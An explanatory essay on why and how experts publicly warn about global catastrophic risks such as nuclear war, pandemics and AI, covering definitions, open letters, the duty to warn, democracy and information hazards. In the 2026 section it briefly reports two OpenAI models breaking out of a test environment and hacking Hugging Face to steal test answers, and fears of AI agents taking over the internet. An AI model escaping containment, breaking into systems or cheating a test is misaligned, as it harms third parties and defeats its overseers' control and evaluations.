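# Public communication of global catastrophic risk: why experts speak out and what it costs them

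## What is global catastrophic risk, and who speaks about it in public?

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human civilisation across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden changes in the climate, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, and the misuse or failure of new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). A small research field studies these dangers collectively, and far more specialists each work on just one. Both groups must decide whether to address only their colleagues or also the officials and citizens who would have to act on their findings.

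Existential risk, a narrower term, means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On most definitions, every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. Neither term has a settled boundary. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, noted that one proposal counts an event as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, while another requires the death of a tenth of the world's population. A tenth of today's population is about 800 million people, eighty times the first proposal's death threshold. The influenza of 1918 killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, at most about one person in twenty, so it counts as a global catastrophe only under the first proposal.

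The dispute over "existential" is more fundamental, because it concerns values. The U.S. Code definition, which Congress adopted in 2022, limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers helped found the field, also counts anything that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this builds one group's idea of a good future into what looks like a technical term. They point out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress, Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. An expert who uses the word in an interview may intend the wider meaning, while most listeners will probably take it to mean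 that everyone dies.

Nuclear war is the clearest example of a risk that fits the first term but, on the evidence so far, not the second. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argued that it could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but that in any credible scenario enough people would survive to repopulate the earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh is a little more guarded, arguing that a nuclear war probably would not cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to cope with later threats. The severity depends heavily on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. One modelling team estimates that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States. Another expects much less soot and a milder outcome.

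People have often claimed that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. Scouras traced these claims from the 1942 worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, through fallout and the loss of the ozone layer, to nuclear winter. He attributed some of these fears to honest ignorance, but he also suspected that some campaigners and scientists thought disarmament would win more support if people believed the whole species was at stake.

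### Why these risks are hard to talk about

The worst global catastrophes are either extremely rare in the historical record or absent from it, so experts have far less data than a road-safety expert who can point to last year's crashes. The deep past offers some evidence about natural hazards. One group of researchers estimated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. Critics of that figure note that early humans did not depend on power grids and global food trade. Dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics, have no comparable record, so experts rely on models and judgement.

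Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ enormously. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and the most common range, 1 to 9 per cent, accounted for only 18 of them. People with first-hand experience can disagree widely too. Scouras notes that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. On engineered pandemics, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of authors calls the chance of full extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

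The harm may also never arrive, and its absence is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after the Lugar survey. That refuted anyone who had answered 100 per cent, but it favoured an expert who had said 5 per cent over one who had said 50 by less than two to one. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance of a Cuba-style crisis ending in nuclear use at between 1 and 2 in 1,000. If that is right and stays constant, there is a more than 80 per cent chance that a century passes without such an event, so Hellman could be correct and still look like an alarmist for life. A warning that worked would also look like a false alarm, because the disaster it described would not have happened.

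### Five kinds of public engagement

Public engagement means any work by an expert to inform, listen to or persuade people outside the research field. It varies by audience and by how far the expert takes a side. An expert who only explains a risk takes no side on what to do about it, while one who argues in public for a particular decision is doing policy advocacy.

Suppose a physicist models the smoke from burning cities, and her results suggest that even a regional nuclear war would ruin several years of harvests. Her most discreet option is to brief a handful of defence officials in private, show them the range of results and the assumptions behind it, and leave the choice of policy to them. This is an insider strategy, which means advising officials directly, usually in private and in politically neutral terms. Baum (2026), who co-founded a research institute on these risks, describes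 most of his professional community's work this way and has come to regret that it leaves out ordinary citizens.

When the same physicist gives formal testimony to a legislative committee, her words go on the record and politicians with opposing aims can question her. Eventually one of them asks whether the country should cut its arsenal. She cannot answer that from her smoke model alone, because a smaller arsenal might make war less deadly but also more likely, by weakening deterrence. If she says yes, she has moved from explaining a risk to advocating a policy, perhaps without meaning to.

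An expert who comments in the media reaches a larger audience but has less control over her message, because a reporter wants two sentences and chooses which to print. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) represented a careful expert fairly well. It reported that Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, gave credence to the idea that AI could escape human control, and it included his doubts about how feasible the process behind it was, which a shorter report could easily have left out.

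On social media, the physicist can post her graph the same evening without a reporter or an editor. She can include every caveat, though readers may share the graph without them, and anyone can reply to her. She also tends to take sides gradually. For example, her first post might be about soot, and by her fifth she might be replying to a minister who has called the soot a myth.

Last, she can sign an open letter or join a campaign, such as one asking nuclear-armed states to take their missiles off high alert. She then endorses a text that other people have mostly written, usually to make a specific request. But the form of engagement does not determine how far she goes in advocating policy. Some open letters describe a danger without asking for any policy, and an expert can use a television interview to call for a treaty.

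### From the atomic scientists to the AI extinction statement

Modern public warnings about catastrophe began with people who had helped build the thing they warned about. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, according to its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The clock began at seven minutes to midnight, and the editors moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, and back to seventeen in 1991, as the Cold War ended. Since 2007 the setting has also reflected climate change and the life sciences, and more recently AI. On 27 January 2026 the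 *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board set it at 85 seconds, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest it has ever been, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

The Doomsday Clock is a way to get attention, but it measures risk poorly. Scouras complained that nobody has defined its scale, so ten minutes to midnight doesn't necessarily mean half the danger of five. The Clock also did not reflect the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which began and ended while it was showing a period of falling risk. Scouras granted, however, that it had followed broad political trends fairly well.

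In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories, most of them eminent scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Like many later open letters, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto was short, carried famous names and bypassed specialists to address a wider audience. It was motivated largely by fear of fallout, which later research found to be more limited in reach than people then supposed. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan instead used a mass-circulation magazine, describing nuclear winter in *Parade* about a month before he and four colleagues published the scientific paper.

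Institutions that studied all these dangers together came much later. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, wanted the new field to learn from its predecessors, including by repeating its key messages and putting research findings in the public domain. Much of the field's influence has nevertheless come through official channels. Cremer and Kemp describe think tanks carrying its advice into the British government. In the United States, the 2022 law that defined the terms also required a federal assessment of the risks, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out at the research organisation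 RAND.

Warnings about AI have revived the open letter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence calling it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), though the leaders of Meta did not. The statement ranked a danger without calling for a law or a pause, which made it easy to sign. The organisers intended this. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about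 the gravest risks and that they hoped a short text would help.

### Warnings from inside the AI companies in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a more specific request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers feared that AI systems might soon take over AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington* gives an early count of the signatures, which passed 1,300 within days. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into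 another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test.

The letter's wording was a compromise between being blunt and attracting a broad group of signers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), judged it about as explicit as it could be while still attracting those names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called it "softpedaling" and compared its signers to engineers who expect a bridge to fall but begin by praising the commute. The signers were only a small share of staff, nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic and about 3 per cent at OpenAI according to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduced, but they included both companies' most senior scientists.

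The heads of the companies went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had been convinced by AI's growing part in building its own successors and by the Hugging Face attack, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not, and held that each company should set its own pace, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks,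 mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its makers intend). He still regarded a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

These executives are warning about their own creation, as the atomic scientists did in 1945, but unlike those scientists they have products to sell. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the September statements would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November.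 Fair or not, the charge does not fit a university physicist with a smoke model, who has no share price to protect and no communications department. The reception of these executives is therefore a poor guide to what an independent researcher should expect.

Reporters now ask independent researchers whether the executives' warnings are right, and the researchers disagree with one another. Some of the analysts who spoke to ABC News in September thought catastrophe was likely unless the industry adopted adequate safeguards. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI and cybersecurity, thought existential risk received more media attention than its likelihood warranted.

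## Why should these experts speak to policymakers and the public?

Sauvik Das and the analysts who disagreed with him could all have declined to talk to ABC News. Few research jobs require speaking outside the field, and researchers who do so lose at least some working time. People who think experts on catastrophe should speak anyway usually appeal to society's neglect of rare disasters, a duty to warn, the public's right to decide, or the persuasive power of plain speech. The right audience depends on the argument. A private briefing to a minister might be enough to correct neglect, but it would not let the public decide.

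### Neglect of rare disasters

People learn about danger mostly from experience, and they have no experience of very rare disasters. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener built on this idea in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). His title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking a little more. Fishing villages can see the catch shrink and agree on limits, but nobody can learn that way from a catastrophe that happens once in ten thousand years, or from one that would leave no one able to apply the lesson.

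Wiener gave three causes for the neglect of catastrophic risks. The first is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so they worry about floods just after a flood and give little thought to events that have never happened. The second is numbness to large numbers. William Desvousges and colleagues, in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The third cause is institutional. Courts and voters mostly punish carelessness after it has caused harm. A firm has little more to fear from lawsuits if its product might kill a billion people than if it might kill a thousand, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a billion deaths, and the courts might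 no longer be operating.

This argument depends on societies spending too little on prevention. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that they do, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe. They deliberately avoid the popular argument that gives overwhelming weight to people who may live in the far future. That argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and a democratic government could not act on it. Somebody also has to supply the knowledge that experience does not, and the people who study these events are nearly the only ones who can.

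Experts have biases of their own. People who think a danger is trivial seldom spend a career on it, so the people who study it tend to consider it serious. The field's attention is also lopsided. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found that around a quarter of the field's publications each year concern AI, whereas people outside the field probably think first of climate change and nuclear war. The public is not always complacent, either. Cremer and Kemp point to surveys that show little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for climate action, and they note that many people complain that citizens are too frightened of nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

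Wiener's first cause can explain both patterns, because it makes people worry too much about dangers with a vivid example and too little about dangers without one. Neglect is therefore a good reason to speak about a volcanic eruption that would cut harvests worldwide, and a weaker reason to repeat that a nuclear war would be terrible. Where the public already worries but governments still do little, experts might add something with a costed proposal, but not with another warning. Experts' own bias is a real problem, but keeping quiet in public does not remove it, and outsiders can correct a published estimate more easily than one given to a minister in confidence.

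### The duty to warn, and the 1 per cent danger

Some people think an expert would owe a warning even to a public with no biases at all. Their argument is short:

1. Anyone who knows of a grave danger to others, and can warn them at small cost, ought to do so.
2. Researchers know of grave dangers that most of the people exposed to them do not.
3. Researchers can warn those people at small cost.
4. Therefore, they ought to.

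American law recognises a narrow version of the first premise. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, which may mean warning that person.

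The case is a rather poor analogy for scientists. Physicists don't have the kind of professional responsibility for other people's missiles that a therapist has for a patient. Tarasoff could also have left town, but nobody can move out of reach of a nuclear winter, and a warning that people can't act on may only frighten them. People who can do little alone can still press a government to store grain or take missiles off high alert, but only if they have heard of the danger. So I think experts still have a duty to warn, though they owe it to people more as citizens than as potential victims. The third premise is weaker, because a public warning can seriously harm the expert.

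An expert who sees only a 1 per cent chance that everyone will die this century still thinks each person faces a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that figure as the highest yearly risk of death that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial hazard. People would expect an airline to disclose a risk this high. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies also amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the 1 per cent applied to a single decade, the yearly risk would be ten times the limit.

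However, multiplying a small chance by a huge loss can also justify acting on absurd claims. Cremer and Kemp retell Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that by this calculation Pascal should hand over his wallet. If the duty to warn rested on multiplication alone, experts would have to warn about any sufficiently terrible scenario, no matter how unlikely. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold or a plausibility test to avoid directing attention to highly improbable or fictional events.

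One per cent is nowhere near the wizard's odds, so the harder question is where the figure comes from. An engineer who has counted valve failures and an expert who merely cannot rule out a disaster may both say "1 per cent", but only the engineer's figure is based on measurement. There may also be many such dangers. If a hundred experts each warned of a separate danger with a true 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly two in three, yet around 99 of the warnings would look like false alarms. An expert who sees a 1 per cent danger should therefore warn people, but the warning must include the number, the grounds for it and how far colleagues disagree.

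### Who should decide?

In a paper that proved contentious in their own field, Cremer and Kemp argue that citizens should decide which risks are worth running, not just hear experts' warnings, because expertise cannot settle that question. One of their examples comes from Bostrom, who suggested that if a future invention made mass destruction easy, civilisation might need worldwide surveillance and preventive policing to survive. He imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which state employees would monitor. Technical knowledge cannot determine whether survival would justify such measures. Cremer and Kemp add that the people who give such advice are few and alike. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires supply a disproportionate share of the funding.

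They believe that the future of the species belongs to everyone in it, and that wider groups make better decisions. For the second claim they rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a model that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. The model assumes that members can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. That is reasonable for an engineering puzzle but doubtful for a catastrophe that has never happened, where nobody may ever learn which answer was right. Their third argument, that involving the public is safer, seems stronger to me. Voters would be among the dead, so they are unlikely to approve a gamble that a small group has convinced itself to take, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a minute improvement in humanity's chances of spreading through the galaxy.

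Cremer and Kemp would send policy proposals to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, and would then wait for wider approval. Baum wants experts to be more political and help organise and mobilise citizens. In April 2025 he began a series of articles on democracy and catastrophic risk with one about the decline of public participation and his own "uncomfortable role" in it. By July 2026 he complained that neutral advice to officials fails to build the "political muscle" that citizens need when officials go wrong. He traces much of the decline in American civic life to around the 1970s. This roughly fits the sociologist Theda Skocpol's account, as summarised in Stir to Action's *The Advocacy Implosion*, in which professional advocates displaced associations run by ordinary members.

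Members of a citizens' assembly are supposed to listen before they decide, whereas people join a mass movement because they already know what they want. Baum thinks history shows that citizen advocacy works, but he accepts that it can also do harm, and he blames opposition to nuclear power on misperceptions of risk. An expert who joins a movement may also have to accept its slogans. Several American campaigns against nuclear weapons won attention with "overly simple remedies", according to *How to Save the World* (2025).

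Experts who address the public may still leave the public out of the decision. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore examined a statement on AI that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. The statement urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but mentioned society only as the beneficiary. Landemore proposed asking people directly what they want from AI, first through a quick worldwide consultation using existing chatbots, then through slower citizens' assemblies. She conceded that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models are not neutral. In September, she called for an assembly independent of both AI companies and governments (Landemore 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

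The most direct challenge to these arguments is that democracy might not be the safest system. The American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and thought they would insist on equal political liberty. In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) reply that such people would also care greatly about existential risk and, because nobody knows which political systems keep it lowest, would refuse to make democracy a requirement of justice. This would leave room for some undemocratic systems that might keep the risk lower.

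But if nobody knows which systems are safest, nobody knows that rule by experts is safer than democracy. Cremer and Kemp can at least cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, although neither finding concerns a threat to the whole species. Porter and Gibbons are also discussing what a constitution needs in order to be just. Their argument gives a volcanologist who already lives in a democracy, such as Japan or Iceland, no reason to keep voters uninformed, even if a better system might be found.

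A more practical worry is that ordinary people cannot estimate sea-level rise. Cremer and Kemp can answer that specialists should keep making the estimates while citizens judge what to do about them. This division is harder to maintain than it sounds, because someone has to choose which dangers and options an assembly hears about, and that person will often be an expert.

### Does plain speech persuade?

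Experts who decide to speak must still decide how bluntly. Soares, who in 2026 accused the AI employees of softpedaling, had explained his reasons in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He also posted it on the forum LessWrong, where it started a long argument.

Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an expert who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to find it shameful. He also argues that a mild request undermines a grave warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He reasons that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that politicians could tell something was "fishy". Finally, he argues that focusing on a more respectable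 worry takes an expert's time away from the real one. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, and he thinks an expert can do this politely while telling a senator that they don't need to agree.

Most of Soares's evidence is anecdotal. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a greater worry. Soares also cites endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and Soares asked readers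 to preorder the book in the same essay. Praise for the book also doesn't show that policy will change.

A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued that a tougher SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not see who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had told the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation. The two barely disagreed about the bill's chances, but they did disagree about what a bill is for. The commenter also thought that attitudes in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved, while Soares gave some of the credit to people who had spent two years speaking bluntly to politicians.

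I think the most serious objection came from a commenter who assumed a 25 per cent chance of disaster. At those odds, the commenter argued, many ways of stopping AI development would make matters worse, so they could not honestly say "this should stop" without specifying how. They drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and did not get the successor they wanted. Another commenter replied that many such experts do wish the race would stop, but leave this out when they explain their reservations to outsiders. The first commenter admitted to sometimes doing this.

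Soares's advice to speak plainly is hardest to follow for experts who put the danger at 1 per cent. A commenter on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* quoted Jeremy Gillen as saying that people constantly hear they should worry about some unlikely event because the consequences would be massive, and have learned to ignore it. Soares replied that experts who argue this way do damage, since hardly anyone who has studied AI thinks the danger is small. Others named exceptions, including Quintin Pope, whose estimate one of them remembered as about 1 per cent. If that is Pope's view, Pope would have to say so to follow Soares's advice. Experts on asteroids and supervolcanoes also normally give low figures. Soares's advice applies to those fields as a rule of honesty, but his claim that plain speech also persuades is much harder to extend to them, because his evidence comes from people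 who say the danger is large.

### The case for restraint

Soares's essay also contains some evidence for the insider strategy. Members of Congress praised his book in private, but none would endorse it in public. Politicians can ask basic questions or change position in a closed meeting without giving rivals anything to use against them. An adviser who stays neutral can also brief the next government, whereas half the legislature may see one who campaigns as an opponent.

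To keep this access, she has to stay silent in public. If the minister ignores her, she cannot easily complain, and outsiders don't know enough to complain for her, a weakness that troubles Baum. In principle, the choice between briefing officials privately and speaking publicly should depend on why nothing has happened so far. An official who has never seen the smoke model needs a briefing, but if he has seen it and decided that grain reserves won't win votes, another briefing is unlikely to help and he needs outside pressure. The public also has a stronger claim to take part when the decision depends on what people value than when it depends on how a filter works.

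A second reason for restraint is that experts may present their values as findings. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. According to Cremer and Kemp, the media repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although Ord used "existential" in its wider, value-laden sense. A number looks scientific to lay readers whatever assumptions went into it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and to study how people might die separately from which futures are worth having.

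Private advice does not avoid this problem. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's book recommended research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development, and that a think tank's report for British policymakers then repeated the recommendation. A reader who did not share the belief that humanity needs advanced technology might well have preferred delay. Somebody is likely to point that out in a public debate, but an official who reads only the advice may never notice that there was a choice.

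Fear can also do political damage. Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them, and they regard human extinction as the perfect excuse. Because of the nuclear threat, American presidents gained sole authority to launch an attack, and secrecy expanded greatly. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's size and severity. This is a correlation, and governments may use such powers when a disaster is already going badly. Still, an expert who describes a threat to everyone's survival should expect somebody to propose drastic measures, and should think beforehand about which ones she would oppose.

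### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. Suppose anyone can open the lock on an office bicycle shed by lifting the handle while turning it. A notice on the door explaining this would warn cyclists, but it would also show thieves how to get in. Emailing the caretaker is safer, and if the caretaker replaces the lock, nobody else needs to know about the fault. If the caretaker ignores three emails, a notice is better for the cyclists than silence, but it can tell them to leave their bicycles elsewhere without explaining how the lock fails.

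Experts can often warn people safely by describing a danger without explaining how to create it, but sometimes drawing attention to the danger is enough to do harm. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The reporter Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer from Kabul and described it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

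Private warnings can draw people towards a technology too. In August 1939 Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working towards one. The letter helped start the American effort that built the bomb. Something similar may have happened with AI. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about advanced AI, had interested many people in building it and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but warnings about AI could plausibly have led some people to work on it.

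How much weight an expert should give to these hazards depends on the subject. A physicist who describes soot in the upper atmosphere tells a belligerent government nothing that would help it win a war. A virologist who explains which changes would make a virus spread more easily may give an attacker the missing information, so she should take the details to a regulator and speak publicly only about the need for better oversight. AI researchers are in a more awkward position, because they often cannot explain why the technology is dangerous without explaining how powerful it might become, and some listeners will take that as a reason to build it first.

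## What can an expert on catastrophe add while a crisis is under way?

Few people outside the field ask about nuclear war until a crisis begins, when journalists suddenly want to know how likely it is. Experts then no longer have to persuade people that the subject matters. But the facts change daily, governments keep the most important ones secret, and specialists on the weapons and the countries at war are already giving interviews. Baum's think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), faced this situation when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it kept an unusually full record of what it said and why.

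### From a statement in March to interviews in the autumn

A week after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, Baum, Barrett and Fitzgerald (2022) wrote in *GCRI statement on the Russian invasion of Ukraine* that the invasion had clearly made nuclear war more likely and that the only question was by how much. They declined to guess, but described two ways a nuclear war could start. Russia might use nuclear weapons deliberately, most likely to escape a humiliating defeat. Or either side, already expecting an attack, might mistake a false alarm for a real attack and launch what it believed was retaliation. A longer war would create more chances for such a mistake.

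GCRI also advised governments to find President Putin a face-saving way to end the war, and to weigh a no-fly zone over Ukraine against the risk of nuclear war. The three signatories found it "deeply uncomfortable" to suggest that popular support for Ukraine might be making things worse. This advice was policy advocacy, and a reader could accept everything they wrote about false alarms and still reject it. The rest of the statement covered the war's effects on other catastrophic risks, which few specialists on Russia would have attempted. For example, Europe might burn more coal for a while to avoid Russian gas, and then switch to clean energy faster.

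The same month, Baum wrote an article for BBC Future, *The risk of nuclear war*. He explained that even the one nuclear war on record is a poor guide to today's risk, because it took place under conditions that no longer exist. He wrote that his group's research draws complaints both from people who think nobody can rigorously quantify the risk and that it is wrong to try, and from people who think any estimate is better than none. Baum saw some merit in both views and said he could not give a precise number.

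In the autumn, as Ukrainian forces advanced and Russian nuclear threats were back in the news, Baum posted ten threads on Twitter. Several covered the probability of nuclear war. Others covered its effects, the harm already done by the war in Ukraine, and the long-term prospects for peace with Russia. One explained why a possible attack with a radioactive "dirty bomb" was no cause for panic. The thread on the continuing argument over probability drew the most attention. Journalists read the threads and got in touch. According to GCRI, coverage followed in Newsweek, on Sky News, Times Radio and Australia's ABC Radio National, and in the Miami Herald, whose publisher distributed the article to 28 other newspapers.

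The institute judged this round of interviews "a success". It believed that it had improved people's understanding of the risk, advanced ideas for reducing it and shown that the media wanted its views. The list of outlets is evidence of media interest but little evidence of better understanding, since nobody measured what readers knew before and after, and 28 of the newspapers ran the same article.

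By the end of the year the institute was considering a change of direction. According to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), very few people in the field were engaging the public, and there was a particular need for people who could put major events in perspective and propose constructive solutions. Because the institute studies many risks, it could move between public debates in response to events. Reporters had also become curious about the field after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose charitable arm had briefly been one of the field's major funders.

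GCRI thought it might be able to handle the downsides of a public profile, including online harassment, which it called "all too common these days". It described no attacks on its own staff. Most surveys of such abuse cover climate and pandemic scientists, whose experiences are only a rough guide to what someone who talks about nuclear war will face. The institute made no final decision. It was running on about $350,000 a year and was about to lose a researcher, so more time with journalists would mean less research.

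### The model behind the comment

Baum could answer reporters' questions partly because the institute had done the groundwork four years earlier. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to list every way one state might come to attack another with nuclear weapons, and found 14.

In six of the scenarios, a government knows it is not under nuclear attack and chooses to strike first. It may be fighting a war, backing one side in someone else's war, or facing a crisis without any fighting. In each case, it may escalate on purpose or by blundering. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes a nuclear attack on it has begun. Four of these start with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four start with a false alarm.

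Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, including the only nuclear war, in 1945. In 1960 a new American radar system in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, with "99.9 percent certainty". During the Cuban missile crisis a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military site in Minnesota. The wrong klaxon then sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear bombers headed for the runway before anyone noticed the mistake. The list gives some idea of how often the first step towards war occurs, but it cannot show how close each incident came to nuclear war. Experts disagree about that. Many incidents came quite close according to one review, but none has since 1945 according to another. Baum and colleagues therefore give no overall probability in their 2018 paper.

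It does give a method for calculating one:

λ = (λ<sub>T</sub> × P<sub>T</sub>) + (λ<sub>F</sub> × P<sub>F</sub>)

Here λ is the expected number of nuclear wars per year. λ<sub>T</sub> is how often a serious threat arises that might provoke a deliberate first strike, and P<sub>T</sub> is the chance that it does. λ<sub>F</sub> and P<sub>F</sub> are the same quantities for false beliefs of being under attack. If λ stays constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in t years is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the chance over a century is 63 per cent.

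An analyst can break each P into steps and give each step a conditional probability, the chance that it happens if the step before it has happened. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Step | Chance, given the step before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian front in Ukraine collapses within three months | 40% | 40% |
| Russia puts its nuclear forces on alert | 25% | 10% |
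| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 10% | 1% |
| The conflict becomes a nuclear war between Russia and NATO | 5% | 0.05% |

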